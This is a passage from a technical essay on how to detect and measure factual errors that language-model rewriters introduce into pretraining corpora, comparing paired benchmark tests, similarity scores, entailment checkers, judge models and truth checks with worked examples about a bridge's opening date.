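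By the same measure, the 3.6-point gain from one rephrasing in Moonshot AI's experiment is almost four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The further 1.6-point gain from using ten rephrasings is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it is less certain.

Damage concentrated in one subject is even harder to find. SimpleQA covers many subjects, and an error about provincial bridges lowers the score only if the test includes a question about those bridges. Specialised tests may not help either. In the *Nature Medicine* study, models trained on vaccine misinformation scored as well on medical benchmarks as models trained without it.

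### Comparing the same questions

Paired comparisons make better use of the test. Both models answer the same questions, so researchers can set aside every question that both get right or both get wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the model trained on the sources gets right, and *c* the number that only the model trained on the rewrites gets right. When *b* and *c* are fairly close:

difference in score = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

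standard error ≈ √(*b* + *c*) / *n*

If the models differed only on the 12 spoiled facts, *b* would be 12 and *c* would be 0. Twelve losses and no gains would be very hard to explain by chance, even though the overall score fell by only 0.27 points.

In practice, two separately trained models also disagree for other reasons, such as their random starting values. If they disagree on 300 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √300, or about 17 questions (0.4 points). That is less than half the standard error for independent scores, so a paired comparison could detect a loss of about 35 questions, or 3 percent of the facts the model would have known, but it would still miss a loss of 12.

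Training several models on each corpus helps to separate these chance disagreements from the effect of the data. Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models, using nine combinations of starting values and document order for each of two corpora and four model sizes. The overall average typically varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points between runs. Adding rewritten tables raised it by about 5 points, which is too much to be chance. But with only one run per corpus, a change of 0.27 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, even if the test had unlimited questions.

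Paired results also give *b* and *c* separately, which is useful whatever the standard error is. If a model gains 257 correct answers and loses 100, researchers can read the passages that covered the 100 lost answers and check whether the rewriter changed them.

### Checking what the model writes about a subject

SimpleQA is nearly useless for small models. The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model answered only 1.9 percent of its questions correctly, so errors in the training data could hardly lower its score. SYNTH's developers used a more suitable test, which *It's All Training* describes in detail. They chose 500 of the Wikipedia articles used to build the corpus and asked the model what it knew about the subject of each one. As in FActScore, a judge model checked each response claim by claim. It labelled each claim as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or inconclusive.

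The test produces two scores. Precision is the share of claims that the article supports, leaving out inconclusive claims, which it neither supports nor contradicts. The other score includes the inconclusive claims in the total and is averaged over the 500 subjects.

| Model | Parameters | Precision | Supported share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH-trained | 0.6 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
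| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH-trained | 13 billion, 1 billion active | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE | 7 billion, 1 billion active | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 16 billion, 2.8 billion active | 82.9% | 38.3% |

"Active" parameters are the ones that a model uses for each token. The smaller SYNTH model did much better than Qwen3-0.6B, although it was trained on less than a hundredth as much text. Among the larger models, the SYNTH model had the highest supported share of all claims but slightly lower precision than the other two.

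To check that the test measures what a model learned from the corpus, the developers repeated it with 600 Wikipedia articles not used to make SYNTH. The larger SYNTH model declined to answer for 67 percent of these subjects, up from 20 percent in the first test, and its precision when it did answer fell from 82 to 62 percent. OLMoE, which had trained on ordinary web text, declined for only 7 percent, and its precision stayed at about 81 percent. The test is therefore sensitive to the training text in a way that a broad benchmark isn't.

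Counting refusals in this kind of test can make a model that knows little look more accurate. The judge also extracted claims from refusals, mostly about the model's own lack of knowledge, and rated 87 percent of the claims it could verify as supported. Including the refusals would have raised the model's precision on the new subjects from 62 to 77 percent.

For rewritten data, the inconclusive claims deserve as much attention as the contradicted ones. A rewriter might invent a Glasgow builder for a bridge, and the new model might repeat the invention. If the source article doesn't mention the builder, the judge would label the claim inconclusive, and it would not count toward precision. Almost half of the smaller SYNTH model's claims were inconclusive. Repeating an invention does lower the supported share of all claims, but adding a true fact that the article leaves out lowers it by the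 same amount.

The test also applies only to statements that the model makes, so a fact that the rewriter dropped may never come up. And the developers didn't train a model on a less faithful version of the same articles. Their results show that researchers can measure a small model's precision on the subjects of its training text, but not how much a given rate of rewriting errors would lower that precision.

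### Asking about the facts that changed

A more direct test would question the trained model about facts that the rewriter is known to have altered. Nguyen and colleagues, Niklaus and colleagues and Yu and Xiong don't report a test of this kind, but it needs no new technology. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers compare a sample of rewrites with their sources. A judge model finds possible changes and people confirm them. For each change, the researchers record the source's version, the rewriter's version and, if they can establish it, the true one.
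2. They write a question about each altered fact. They also write questions about equally obscure facts that the rewriter left alone.
3. They train one model on the sources and another on the rewrites, with the same settings and the same amount of text.
4. For each question, they record whether a model gives the source's version, the rewriter's version or some other answer.

The unaltered facts measure the general benefit of rewriting. If recall of those facts improves while recall of the altered ones gets worse, the test shows both effects, whereas SimpleQA would combine them into one number.

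A test that asks about the altered facts can be far more sensitive because every question bears on the damage. Suppose it has 1,000 questions. The model trained on the sources gives the rewriter's version 2 percent of the time, by coincidence or because it learned the error elsewhere, and the model trained on the rewrites gives it 7 percent of the time. The difference of 5 points is more than five standard errors. To find 1,000 altered facts at the 3.9 percent error rate of SynPro's trained rewriter, researchers would need to check about 26,000 questions and answers.

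To separate the effect of the errors from the effects of style and variety, researchers could correct the known errors in the rewrites by hand and train a third model on the corrected text. Any difference between that model and the one trained on the uncorrected rewrites would come from the errors, apart from random variation between training runs.

If a rewrite adds a detail, the source has no version to compare it with, so researchers would test whether the model repeats the invented detail more often than a model that never saw it. If a rewrite omits a fact, they would measure how often the model fails to recall that fact. Lost qualifiers are the hardest to test, because a short answer rarely shows whether a model has learned "about £4 million" or "exactly £4 million".

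A small model may also fail to learn a fact that it sees only once, whether the fact is true or false. Training a large model from scratch on each version of the corpus would be expensive. It would be cheaper to take a partly trained model and train it further on the original and rewritten versions of the same text, as Moonshot AI did in *Kimi K2*. That experiment would have tested for the damage directly if it had included questions about passages that the rewriter had altered. Repeating the text ten times would probably exaggerate the damage compared with ordinary pretraining, so researchers would also need to vary how often the false version appears.

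## Can a filter tell whether a rewrite agrees with its source?

Catching an error before training takes far fewer resources than measuring its effect on a finished model. A developer who has rewritten a page still has the original, so software can compare the two and discard the rewrite if they disagree. Suppose the source contains "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost about £4 million", and the rewriter copies the sentence but changes the year to 1935. Six kinds of fidelity check are in common use, and some are much more likely than others to catch this change.

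| Check | What it compares | Output | Cost | Likely to catch 1935? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | Vectors for the texts or their words | One number | Very low | No |
| Name and number matching | Names and numbers in the rewrite with those in the source | Unmatched items | Very low | Yes, unless 1935 appears elsewhere on the page |
| Entailment model | Each sentence of the rewrite with the source | Probability of support | Low | Yes |
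| Question answering | Answers taken from each text | Share of answers that match | Medium | Yes, if a question covers the date |
| Claim-by-claim check | Each claim in the rewrite with the source | Unsupported claims | High | Yes |
| Judge model | The two whole texts | A verdict or a list of errors | Low to very high | Usually |

None of these checks tests whether the bridge really opened in 1932.

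### Similarity scores

The simplest similarity score turns each text into a single vector and measures how closely the two vectors align, as the WRAP team did. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a more detailed method for comparing machine-written text with a reference text. A small language model turns every token into a vector that depends on the words around it. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between token *i* of the rewrite and token *j* of the source, and the texts have *m* and *n* tokens, then:

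*P* = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

*R* = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

BERTScore = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* pairs each token of the rewrite with the most similar token in the source and averages the similarities, so an invented paragraph lowers it. *R* does the same from source to rewrite, so a missing paragraph lowers it.

The changed date hardly affects either number. Counting each word as one token, nine of the ten words in the bridge sentence are the same. If identical words have a similarity of 1, and 1935 and 1932 have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.99. Even if the two years had a similarity of 0, the score would be 0.90. On a page of 1,000 words, the same error would lower the score by about 0.0001. A correct paraphrase such as "Opened in 1932, the crossing cost roughly £4 million" would probably score lower than the false copy because more of its words differ. A stricter threshold would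 therefore remove good paraphrases before it removed the copy with the wrong date.

Tests of BERTScore support this. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that it does not penalise changed numbers, shifted dates and times, or swapped pronouns. In four examples of damaging edits, the score rose by 0.17 to 0.52 percent. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a paper on recovering language from brain recordings, warns that such scores can also penalise a reversed negation or dropped content too lightly. Fixed outputs that ignored the recordings still got more than trivial scores.

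BERTScore is slightly sensitive to numbers. *FinNuE* (2025) tested it on financial statements with altered figures, and it scored the closest figure above the farthest one about 92 percent of the time. But a filter has to apply one threshold to every page rather than rank versions of the same sentence, and *FinNuE* found that the same numerical error changes the score by different amounts in different sentences. A version of the scoring model trained on financial text did no better.

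Yu and Xiong used a BERTScore threshold of 0.65 for RePro because about two-thirds of the rewrites from ordinary prompting scored higher, which left their rewriter room to improve. That is a reasonable way to set a training reward, which was their purpose, but it doesn't show that 0.65 separates accurate rewrites from inaccurate ones. A developer who used it as a filter would discard about a third of prompted rewrites, mostly those that changed the wording or content most. The filter would remove pages that had strayed from the subject but keep the bridge sentence with the wrong year.

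Switching to another similarity model doesn't solve the problem. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the paper on SynPro, replaced BERTScore with a newer embedding model, and the average benchmark score of the model trained on the rewrites barely changed, from 0.5027 to 0.5017. A third model gave SynPro's paraphrases an average similarity of 0.94, which the researchers took as confirmation that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. But all three models probably miss the same small errors, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

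One of SynPro's examples contains an error of this kind. The source advises nervous students to imagine "missing problems and staying calm", so that a wrong answer won't make them panic. The rewrite tells them to imagine "bypassing difficult problems", which means skipping questions. Most of the surrounding text is nearly a copy of the source, so a similarity score would be unlikely to catch the change.

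Moonshot AI's check for Kimi K2 may have the same weakness. As an initial quality control step, the company checked each rephrased passage for "semantic alignment" with its source. *Kimi K2* gives no method, threshold or rejection rate. The term "semantic alignment" suggests a similarity score but could also describe a judge model, which would be much more likely to catch a wrong date. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much the check contributed to the model's better factual recall.

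### Matching names and numbers

A program that checks whether each number in the rewrite also appears in the source would flag 1935. This check takes very little compute and requires no information about bridges. SynPro's name check would probably miss the error because its software doesn't look for dates.

Number matching also raises false alarms. If the source has "forty-three thousand" and the rewrite has "43,000", the program needs a rule to treat them as equal. A rewrite that correctly changes "1932" to "the early 1930s" could also fail the check. Developers can write rules for the common cases, but each rule that allows more variation could also let an error through.

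The more serious weakness is that a rewrite can be wrong without introducing new names or figures. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, give an example about the electronics company Philips. In the source, Philips sells more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate Philips for a month before concluding that it can continue operating. In the summary, the police investigate Amazon after a "record number of sales" and order it to cease operations. The summary has the wrong company, the opposite outcome and an unsupported record. It would still pass a matching check, because Amazon appears in the source and the summary introduces no other names or figures.

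Matching would also miss the wrong year if 1935 appeared in the source for another reason, such as being the year the bridge's toll ended. This is most likely with long pages that contain many dates.

### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates the probability that a source text supports a statement. Older measures mostly counted shared words, and *TRUE* (2022) describes such counts as only weakly correlated with factual consistency. An entailment model learns from labelled examples of supported and unsupported statements, so it can learn that one changed word matters even when all the others match. The bridge sentence should be an easy case, because the source contains nearly the same sentence with a different year.

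These models can be small enough to run on a large corpus. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) tested MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, and its own 1-billion-parameter model. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of real errors that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect model scores 100.

| Model | Small edits to news summaries | Errors that occurred naturally |
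|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| Harary and colleagues' model | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The small edits, such as a swapped name or an added negation, closely resemble the changed date. The natural errors came from text that language models wrote from supplied documents, and people marked the false passages in that text. These errors are closer to what a rewriter produces, and both models did much worse on them.

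The gap in F1 probably overstates how much harder the natural errors are to detect. Harary and colleagues balanced supported and unsupported text in the set of small edits but don't report doing so for the natural errors, and F1 usually falls when errors are rarer. They also tested the models on unfinished sentences, to catch errors while a model is still writing. MiniCheck was trained on complete sentences, so it would presumably do better as an ordinary filter. Even so, a high score on deliberately altered sentences is a poor predictor of how many real rewriting errors a filter will catch.

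### Questions and single claims

Another approach is to generate questions from the rewrite and answer each one twice, once from each text. If the answers to "When did the bridge open?" are 1935 and 1932, the mismatch reveals the error. Generating the questions from the source instead can detect omissions, because the rewrite won't contain answers to questions about the facts it omits.

The method depends on the questions. If none covers the opening date, the error goes undetected. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also point out that a question written from a text with an error can repeat that error. For example, "Why did the police investigate Amazon?" assumes the wrong company. SynPro's reversed question about the militia system has the same flaw.

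A claim-by-claim check, such as FActScore, checks "The bridge opened in 1935" separately, so the rest of a long page can't dilute a wrong date as it does in a similarity score. But splitting a text into claims can lose information. "The Allies withdrew despite initial advances" describes two events and a contrast between them, and a list of events may leave out the contrast.

Checking each claim separately also takes a lot of computation. If a rewrite contains 25 claims, the check needs one step to extract them and 25 more to test them, each with the source in the model's context. Developers can reduce this by testing several claims together or reusing the model's processing of the source, but the check still takes far more computation than a similarity score.

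Checking each claim separately takes more work but doesn't always give a better result. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had four large models look for errors in news summaries. When the models checked one claim at a time, they found 48 percent of the errors on average. When they read the whole summary and reasoned freely before listing its errors, they found 57 percent. The share of reported errors that were real was about the same for both methods.

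### Judge models

A judge model can read the source and the rewrite together, and it doesn't need the error to fit a particular format. It could catch the wrong bridge date, the word "casualties" in RePro's Gallipoli rewrite, or the altered advice to nervous students. Whether it does depends on the model, the prompt and how obvious the error is.

SynPro's judge is a version of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 10,000 labels from a larger model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and it agreed with held-out labels 95 percent of the time. This is a practical way to get a judge that takes little compute to run, but the labels came from another model rather than from people. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of error, the smaller judge will learn to miss it too, and you couldn't detect the problem from the agreement rate.

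A judge can also score well overall and still do poorly on difficult cases. If one in twenty held-out examples contained a subtle error, a judge that missed all of those errors but got everything else right would score 95 percent. SynPro's untrained rewriter was unfaithful about two-thirds of the time, so many of its mistakes were probably easy to spot. A judge needs separate scores for obvious and subtle errors.

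Peisakhovsky and colleagues' benchmark, FINAL, is a harder test, in which a model has to describe each error in 1,405 news summaries. The best of the four models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67 percent of the errors, and 66 percent of the errors it reported were real. All four models date from 2024, so newer ones probably do better. But developers need to check billions of documents and may not be able to afford the newest large models.

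A filter's task is easier than this test, because a filter can reject a rewrite after finding a single error. But the models missed more faulty summaries when the researchers asked only whether a summary was consistent with its source than when they asked for a list of every error. Developers who want to catch subtle errors should therefore ask for a list and reject any rewrite with a listed error, although this also rejects more good rewrites.

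Some of those false rejections would come from omissions. The models often reported missing information as an error, even though they were instructed to check only the statements in the summary. This would be a nuisance in a training pipeline, where the rewriter is supposed to leave out menus and advertisements. The models also often made the mistake of rejecting statements that follow from the source but don't appear there word for word.

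Human annotators miss errors too. FINAL takes its summaries from an older dataset, whose annotators had marked 500 of the selected summaries as consistent with their sources. Peisakhovsky and colleagues reviewed possible errors suggested by a language model and found real ones in 128 of the 500. Developers who measure a judge against a single round of human labels may therefore count some of its correct rejections as mistakes.

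Having the model reason before answering raised the average share of errors found from 41 to 57 percent, but generating that reasoning takes computing time. RePro's 4-billion-parameter rewriter needed 1,536 hours on an H100, one of NVIDIA's AI chips, to rewrite 72 billion tokens. ReWire's 70-billion-parameter model, which writes a plan before each rewrite, needed 63,360 hours for the same amount of text. A large judge that wrote out its reasoning for every page could take many times more computing time than the rewriting. Running a small judge on the whole corpus and using the large one on a sample, to measure what the small one misses, would take less.

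### How many errors get through

The effect of a filter depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of rewrites that are unfaithful, *φ* the share of faithful rewrites that the filter keeps, and *ψ* the share of unfaithful ones that it keeps. Then:

unfaithful share of kept rewrites = *pψ* / (*pψ* + (1 − *p*)*φ*)

Suppose a developer has 1,000 rewrites, of which 100 are unfaithful, and filters them with a judge that classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. The filter keeps 855 faithful rewrites and 5 unfaithful ones, so about 0.6 percent of the kept rewrites are unfaithful. It discards 95 unfaithful rewrites and 45 faithful ones, so about a third of the discarded rewrites are faithful.

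If the errors are subtle and the judge catches only 60 percent of them, which is plausible given the results on FINAL, 40 unfaithful rewrites remain. The table compares these cases with a similarity threshold that discards a third of the rewrites, assuming that similarity scores are unrelated to factual errors.

| Filter | Rewrites kept | Unfaithful share of kept | Faithful share of discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
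| None | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| Similarity threshold unrelated to errors | 667 | 10% | 90% |
| Judge that catches 95% of errors | 860 | 0.6% | 32% |
| Judge that catches 60% of errors | 895 | 4.5% | 43% |

The similarity threshold discards the most text but leaves the error rate unchanged. A high rejection rate is therefore not evidence that a filter works. A developer who published a rejection rate would also need to report what a sample of the kept and discarded rewrites contained.

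The result also depends heavily on how often the rewriter is unfaithful. If 65 percent of its rewrites are unfaithful, as with SynPro's untrained model, the judge that is right 95 percent of the time discards more than 60 percent of all the rewrites, and about 9 percent of those it keeps are still unfaithful. A rewriter that is unfaithful 4 percent of the time would do better than that without a filter. Filtering would lower its rate to about 0.2 percent, but more than half of the discarded rewrites would be faithful.

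Combining checks can help when they miss different errors. Number matching catches a wrong date that a judge overlooks, but it can't detect a wrong verb, which a judge can catch. However, combined checks also reject more good rewrites. If two checks each reject 5 percent of good rewrites and their mistakes are unrelated, together they reject almost 10 percent.

These calculations count a page with one wrong date the same as a page with ten invented facts, although the page with ten is easier for a filter to catch. The unfaithful rewrites that pass the filter should therefore have fewer errors per page than the unfaithful rewrites did before filtering, but a larger share of those errors should be subtle.

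### When the judge shares the rewriter's beliefs

The judge in the calculation catches the same share of errors whatever they are about. A real judge will probably miss more of them when it has learned the same thing as the rewriter. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found evidence of this in the errors that their models missed. The most common kind was a true statement that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu, although the article doesn't name it.

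To find out why the models missed such additions, the researchers ran two tests on GPT-4o. They first measured the probability it assigned to the added facts being true, which was close to 100 percent for most of them. They then replaced the added facts with similar but false ones, for example by moving a protest to a different British city, and GPT-4o caught 88.1 percent of these. The false facts were in the same places as the originals, so the model had evidently missed the originals because it had already learned that they were true.

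This failure may do little harm to a training corpus, since the statements that get through are true. It is dangerous when both models have learned the same falsehood, such as the wrong name for the bridge's builder.

A changed date should be easier for the judge to catch than an added builder's name, even when both models have learned the error, because the source gives a different year. To catch an addition, the judge has to detect that the fact is missing from the source. The rewriter is also more likely to add facts to pages with little information, and those pages contain nothing to contradict the additions.

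Errors that the rewriter and the judge share can make up most of what passes the filter, even if there are only a modest number of them. Suppose a rewriter makes 100 errors, and the judge also treats 30 of them as true. If the judge catches 95 percent of the other 70 but none of the 30, three or four of the ordinary errors survive along with all 30 shared ones. The filter has removed two-thirds of the errors, but about nine in ten of those left are shared. The shared errors are also likely to be the consistent kind that Krestnikov's models learned most readily.

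Using a judge from another developer should reduce the overlap. SynPro, for example, pairs an OLMo rewriter with a Qwen judge. Some overlap will remain, because most models learn from much of the same web text and may pick up the same common mistakes. A developer could also require the judge to quote the source sentence that supports each claim, then use a simple program to confirm that the sentence appears in the source. The judge might still quote an irrelevant sentence, but it could no longer approve a claim from memory alone.

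### How good does an imperfect filter have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when filtered synthetic data is good enough to train on. In their main theorem, a generator gives each example one of two labels, and a share *p* of the labels is wrong. A filter keeps correct labels with probability *φ* and wrong ones with probability *ψ*, and a simple classifier trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if *p* is below this breakdown point:

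*p*\* = 1 / (1 + *ψ*/*φ*)

Above the breakdown point, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the right rule. It succeeds when most of the labels left after filtering are correct, which happens when (1 − *p*)*φ* > *pψ*, or equivalently *p* < *p*\*.

Without a filter, the breakdown point is an error rate of 50 percent. It rises to about 70 percent with a judge that catches 60 percent of errors and keeps 95 percent of good examples, and to 95 percent with a judge that catches 95 percent of errors and keeps 95 percent of good examples. An error rate of 10 percent is far below all three, so by this standard even unfiltered rewrites would be safe.

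That conclusion doesn't carry over to individual facts. In the theorem, millions of labels can correct one another because they all follow the same rule. Accurate dates for other bridges don't help a model learn when this one opened, so a few bad rewrites of its page can outnumber the correct date, however clean the rest of the corpus is. The theorem also assumes that the filter decides on each example independently, but a judge that has a fact wrong will make the same mistake on every page where that fact matters.

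Feng and colleagues also ran experiments in which the theory was only a rough guide. In one, they trained a model to calculate eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space), then trained new models on its answers. With no filter, a new model did worse than the original even after training on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the original had. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. Even a poor filter was useful on this task. The new models started to beat the original at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to a filter that keeps every correct answer and slightly more than half of the wrong ones.

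The model's own confidence was a poor filter. The model produced 50 candidate answers to each problem. At least one was within 1 percent of the correct solution for 60.4 percent of problems, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2 percent. Developers shouldn't expect a rewriter's confidence in its own text to show which rewrites are faithful to their sources.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better filter either. In another experiment, researchers used a version of Llama 3 to select the best of the news summaries that Llama 2, a weaker summarizer, had written. Training on Llama 3's selection worked about as well as training on a random one, while Llama 2's own selection worked better than both. But the researchers kept the summaries that Llama 3 rated most probable, without having it compare their claims with the articles. They also scored the results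 by word overlap with human summaries, which is a poor measure of factual accuracy. A stronger model instructed to look for unsupported claims could still be the better filter.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied repeated rounds of filtering and retraining. They argue that Feng and colleagues' model of errors as random noise in the labels is too simple. In their analysis, a model estimates the parameters of a linear equation, generates new data, and retrains on whatever a filter accepts. The results of a single round change gradually with the quality of the filter. Filtering removes some random error but pulls the estimate towards the parameter values built into the filter, so it helps only when the first effect is larger.

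Over many rounds, the filter's beliefs take over. If *θ*ₖ is the estimate after *k* rounds and *θ*꜀ is the centre of what the filter believes, the expected squared distance between them satisfies:

E‖*θ*ₖ − *θ*꜀‖² ≤ *ρ*²ᵏ × E‖*θ*₀ − *θ*꜀‖² + sampling noise

Here *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1, so the first term shrinks with every round, and the noise disappears as the amount of accepted data grows. The estimate therefore converges to *θ*꜀ whether or not *θ*꜀ is the true value, and a stricter filter only makes it converge faster.

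Experiments with handwritten digits followed a similar pattern. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a filter rated most realistic. The images improved quickly and then levelled off with a strong filter, but with weaker filters they stopped improving early or got worse. The researchers think the filter also rejected too many of the unusual digits that were harder to generate. A text filter could likewise reject too many accurate rewrites about unfamiliar subjects, making rare facts even rarer.

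Returning to the original pages in every round, as SynPro does, limits this effect because the pages add information that came from neither the rewriter nor the judge. The risk is greater for facts that the judge consistently gets wrong. A judge reused across corpora can keep approving the same false addition and rejecting rewrites that state the fact correctly, and a stricter threshold would not fix that.

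## Can a filter tell whether a document is true?

A filter that caught every departure from the source would still keep faithful rewrites of pages that are false, outdated or one-sided, and a model trained on them would learn those faults. Someone writing about a bridge may copy the wrong opening year from a guidebook. A page from 2009 may give a toll that has since doubled. A satirical site may report that the council sold the bridge to a collector, and a rewrite in encyclopaedia style removes the tone that marked the story as a joke. If two historians disagree about who designed the bridge, a page by one of them may name only one designer.

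A rewriter that corrects its source causes the opposite problem, because a fidelity check rejects the correction. A truth check may accept the correction, but it may also accept a change that introduces an error. The bridge in the table really opened in 1932, but the judge in the last column has learned the wrong year, 1935, perhaps from the same websites as the rewriter.

| Year on the page | Year in the rewrite | Fidelity check | Truth check with good evidence | Truth check by a misinformed judge |
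|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | Keep | Keep | Reject |
| 1923 | 1923 | Keep | Reject | Reject |
| 1923 | 1932 | Reject | Keep | Reject |
| 1932 | 1935 | Reject | Reject | Keep |
| 1935 | 1935 | Keep | Reject | Keep |

A developer could require a rewrite to pass both checks. If the judge has good evidence, only the correct rewrite in the first row passes, but with the misinformed judge, only the wrong one in the last row does. Accepting rewrites that pass either check is worse, because the copied misprint then gets past both judges. Requiring both checks also rejects good corrections, but there may not be many, since the models in Li and colleagues' experiment rarely corrected plausible wrong names.

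Developers' prompts can be unclear about whether to check text against the source document or against the facts. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining method from Meta in which a strong model rewrites training text and judges new text. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to correct any factual inaccuracies. A separate prompt, for judging factuality, presents the human-written text as accurate. Under that prompt, a statement is correct if general knowledge supports it, but a definite hallucination if it contradicts the human text. A correction of an error in the human text meets both conditions. The two prompts were used in different experiments, so the conflict caused no harm there, but a developer who combined them would have no clear rule for judging the rewriter's corrections.

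### Quality scores that include accuracy

Most developers already rate documents for quality, so the easiest way to check for truth would be to add accuracy to the rating. *DataMan* (2025) describes a model that rates pretraining documents from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including accuracy. Models trained on documents selected with these ratings became better at predicting text and following instructions.

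The rater receives only the document. It can detect that a page contradicts itself or gives a bridge a length of 40,000 kilometres. It can't detect that a page gives the wrong opening year for the bridge, such as 1935, unless it has learned the correct one. A high accuracy rating is therefore better evidence that a document was written carefully than that its statements are true.

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, cannot replace the ratings. *DataMan* compared the two and found that perplexity approximated the ratings poorly on every criterion. Perplexity also misses a false date if the date is plausible, because the model does not assign it a low probability.

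### Judging from memory

Developers can also ask a judge model to look for false statements, but without a reference or a search engine, the model has only the knowledge stored in its parameters. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) tested how well models find errors with that knowledge alone. The researchers, who work for the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, classified the mistakes reported in 234 published corrections. They then planted similar mistakes, such as a wrong name, date or unit, in newspaper articles and asked models to mark the wrong words. Recall is the share of the errors that a model found, and precision is the share of its marks that were right. All figures are percentages.

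| Model | Preparation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Six examples in the prompt | 38.8 | 78.7 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B | Six examples in the prompt | 6.2 | 45.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B | Trained on planted errors | 28.7 | 49.2 | 36.2 |
| Gemma-4-8B | Six examples in the prompt | 8.6 | 51.6 | 14.7 |
| Gemma-4-8B | Trained on planted errors | 21.1 | 56.7 | 30.8 |

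GPT-5.4 missed about three-fifths of the errors. The two smaller models, which are closer to what a developer could afford to run on billions of pages, missed more than nine-tenths until the researchers trained them for the task. On 147 mistakes that the newspaper itself had printed and corrected, GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 16.9. The test probably overstates every model's precision, because 1,100 of the 1,200 articles contained a planted error. In a corpus where most pages are correct, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

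The models did best when the surrounding text revealed the error, and much worse when detection required knowledge about the world. Wrong units and misplaced zeros were relatively easy to catch, since a record body weight of 635 grams is obviously wrong. But language models seldom make that kind of mistake. Iwamoto and colleagues also examined 620 false answers from two collections of hallucinations and found hardly any errors of unit or magnitude. The false answers typically had one name in place of another of the same type, or one number in place of another with the same number of digits, such as 1935 instead of 1932.

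Documents about obscure subjects are even harder to check. Liu and Roth cite research showing that models struggle with less common facts and that giving them retrieved documents helps considerably. A model that judges documents from memory is therefore weakest on the facts for which the fewest other pages could correct an error.

### Giving the judge a reference

Tan and colleagues compared judges with and without a reference, using 200 passages from a cleaned web corpus. Each judge saw the start of a passage, followed by either the original continuation or one written by a model. It labelled the continuation as containing no hallucination, a possible one or a definite one. For model-written continuations, they also tried giving the judge the original as a reference. The table shows the percentage of continuations that each judge labelled as definite hallucinations.

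| Continuation | Prompt | Reference | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Strict, must follow logically | No | 39.5 | 53.0 | 10.8 |
| Original | Factual errors only | No | 7.5 | 31.5 | 0.5 |
| Original | Tolerates odd or creative text | No | 2.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Model-written | Tolerates odd or creative text | No | 43.4 | 53.0 | 9.5 |
| Model-written | Tolerates odd or creative text | Yes | 62.5 | 54.8 | 24.7 |

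Filtering web pages this way is risky because the amount of text removed depends heavily on the judge and the prompt, as the first three rows show. With the tolerant prompt, discarding every definite hallucination would remove a fifth of the original text if GPT-OSS-120B were the judge, 2 percent with GPT-4o and nothing with Llama. The GPT-OSS-120B figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way because the sample was only 200 passages. GPT-4o's rate fell from 39.5 percent with the strict prompt to 2.0 percent with the tolerant one, although the strict prompt also penalised text that was merely incoherent.

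These results don't show which judge was right. After annotating examples by hand, the researchers concluded that GPT-4o was generally the best, but they don't report accuracy against human labels. Instead, they used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for the other two. On the original text without references, Llama matched GPT-4o 71 percent of the time on average and GPT-OSS-120B only 55 percent. Llama matched it that often largely because GPT-4o left most passages unflagged and Llama flagged almost nothing, which makes Llama useless as a filter.

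Tan and colleagues conclude that judges do better with a reference. GPT-4o and Llama reported many more definite hallucinations when they had one. The effect on GPT-OSS-120B is less clear, because the rate it reported barely changed with the tolerant prompt and its average agreement with GPT-4o rose only from 72 to 73 percent.

The reference was also the page's own text, which the judge was told to trust. Giving a judge the source makes the truth check more like a check of fidelity to the source. The judge will find more contradictions, including places where the rewrite contradicts the page's errors. A reference helps to establish truth only if it is more reliable than the text being checked, and a random web page may not be.

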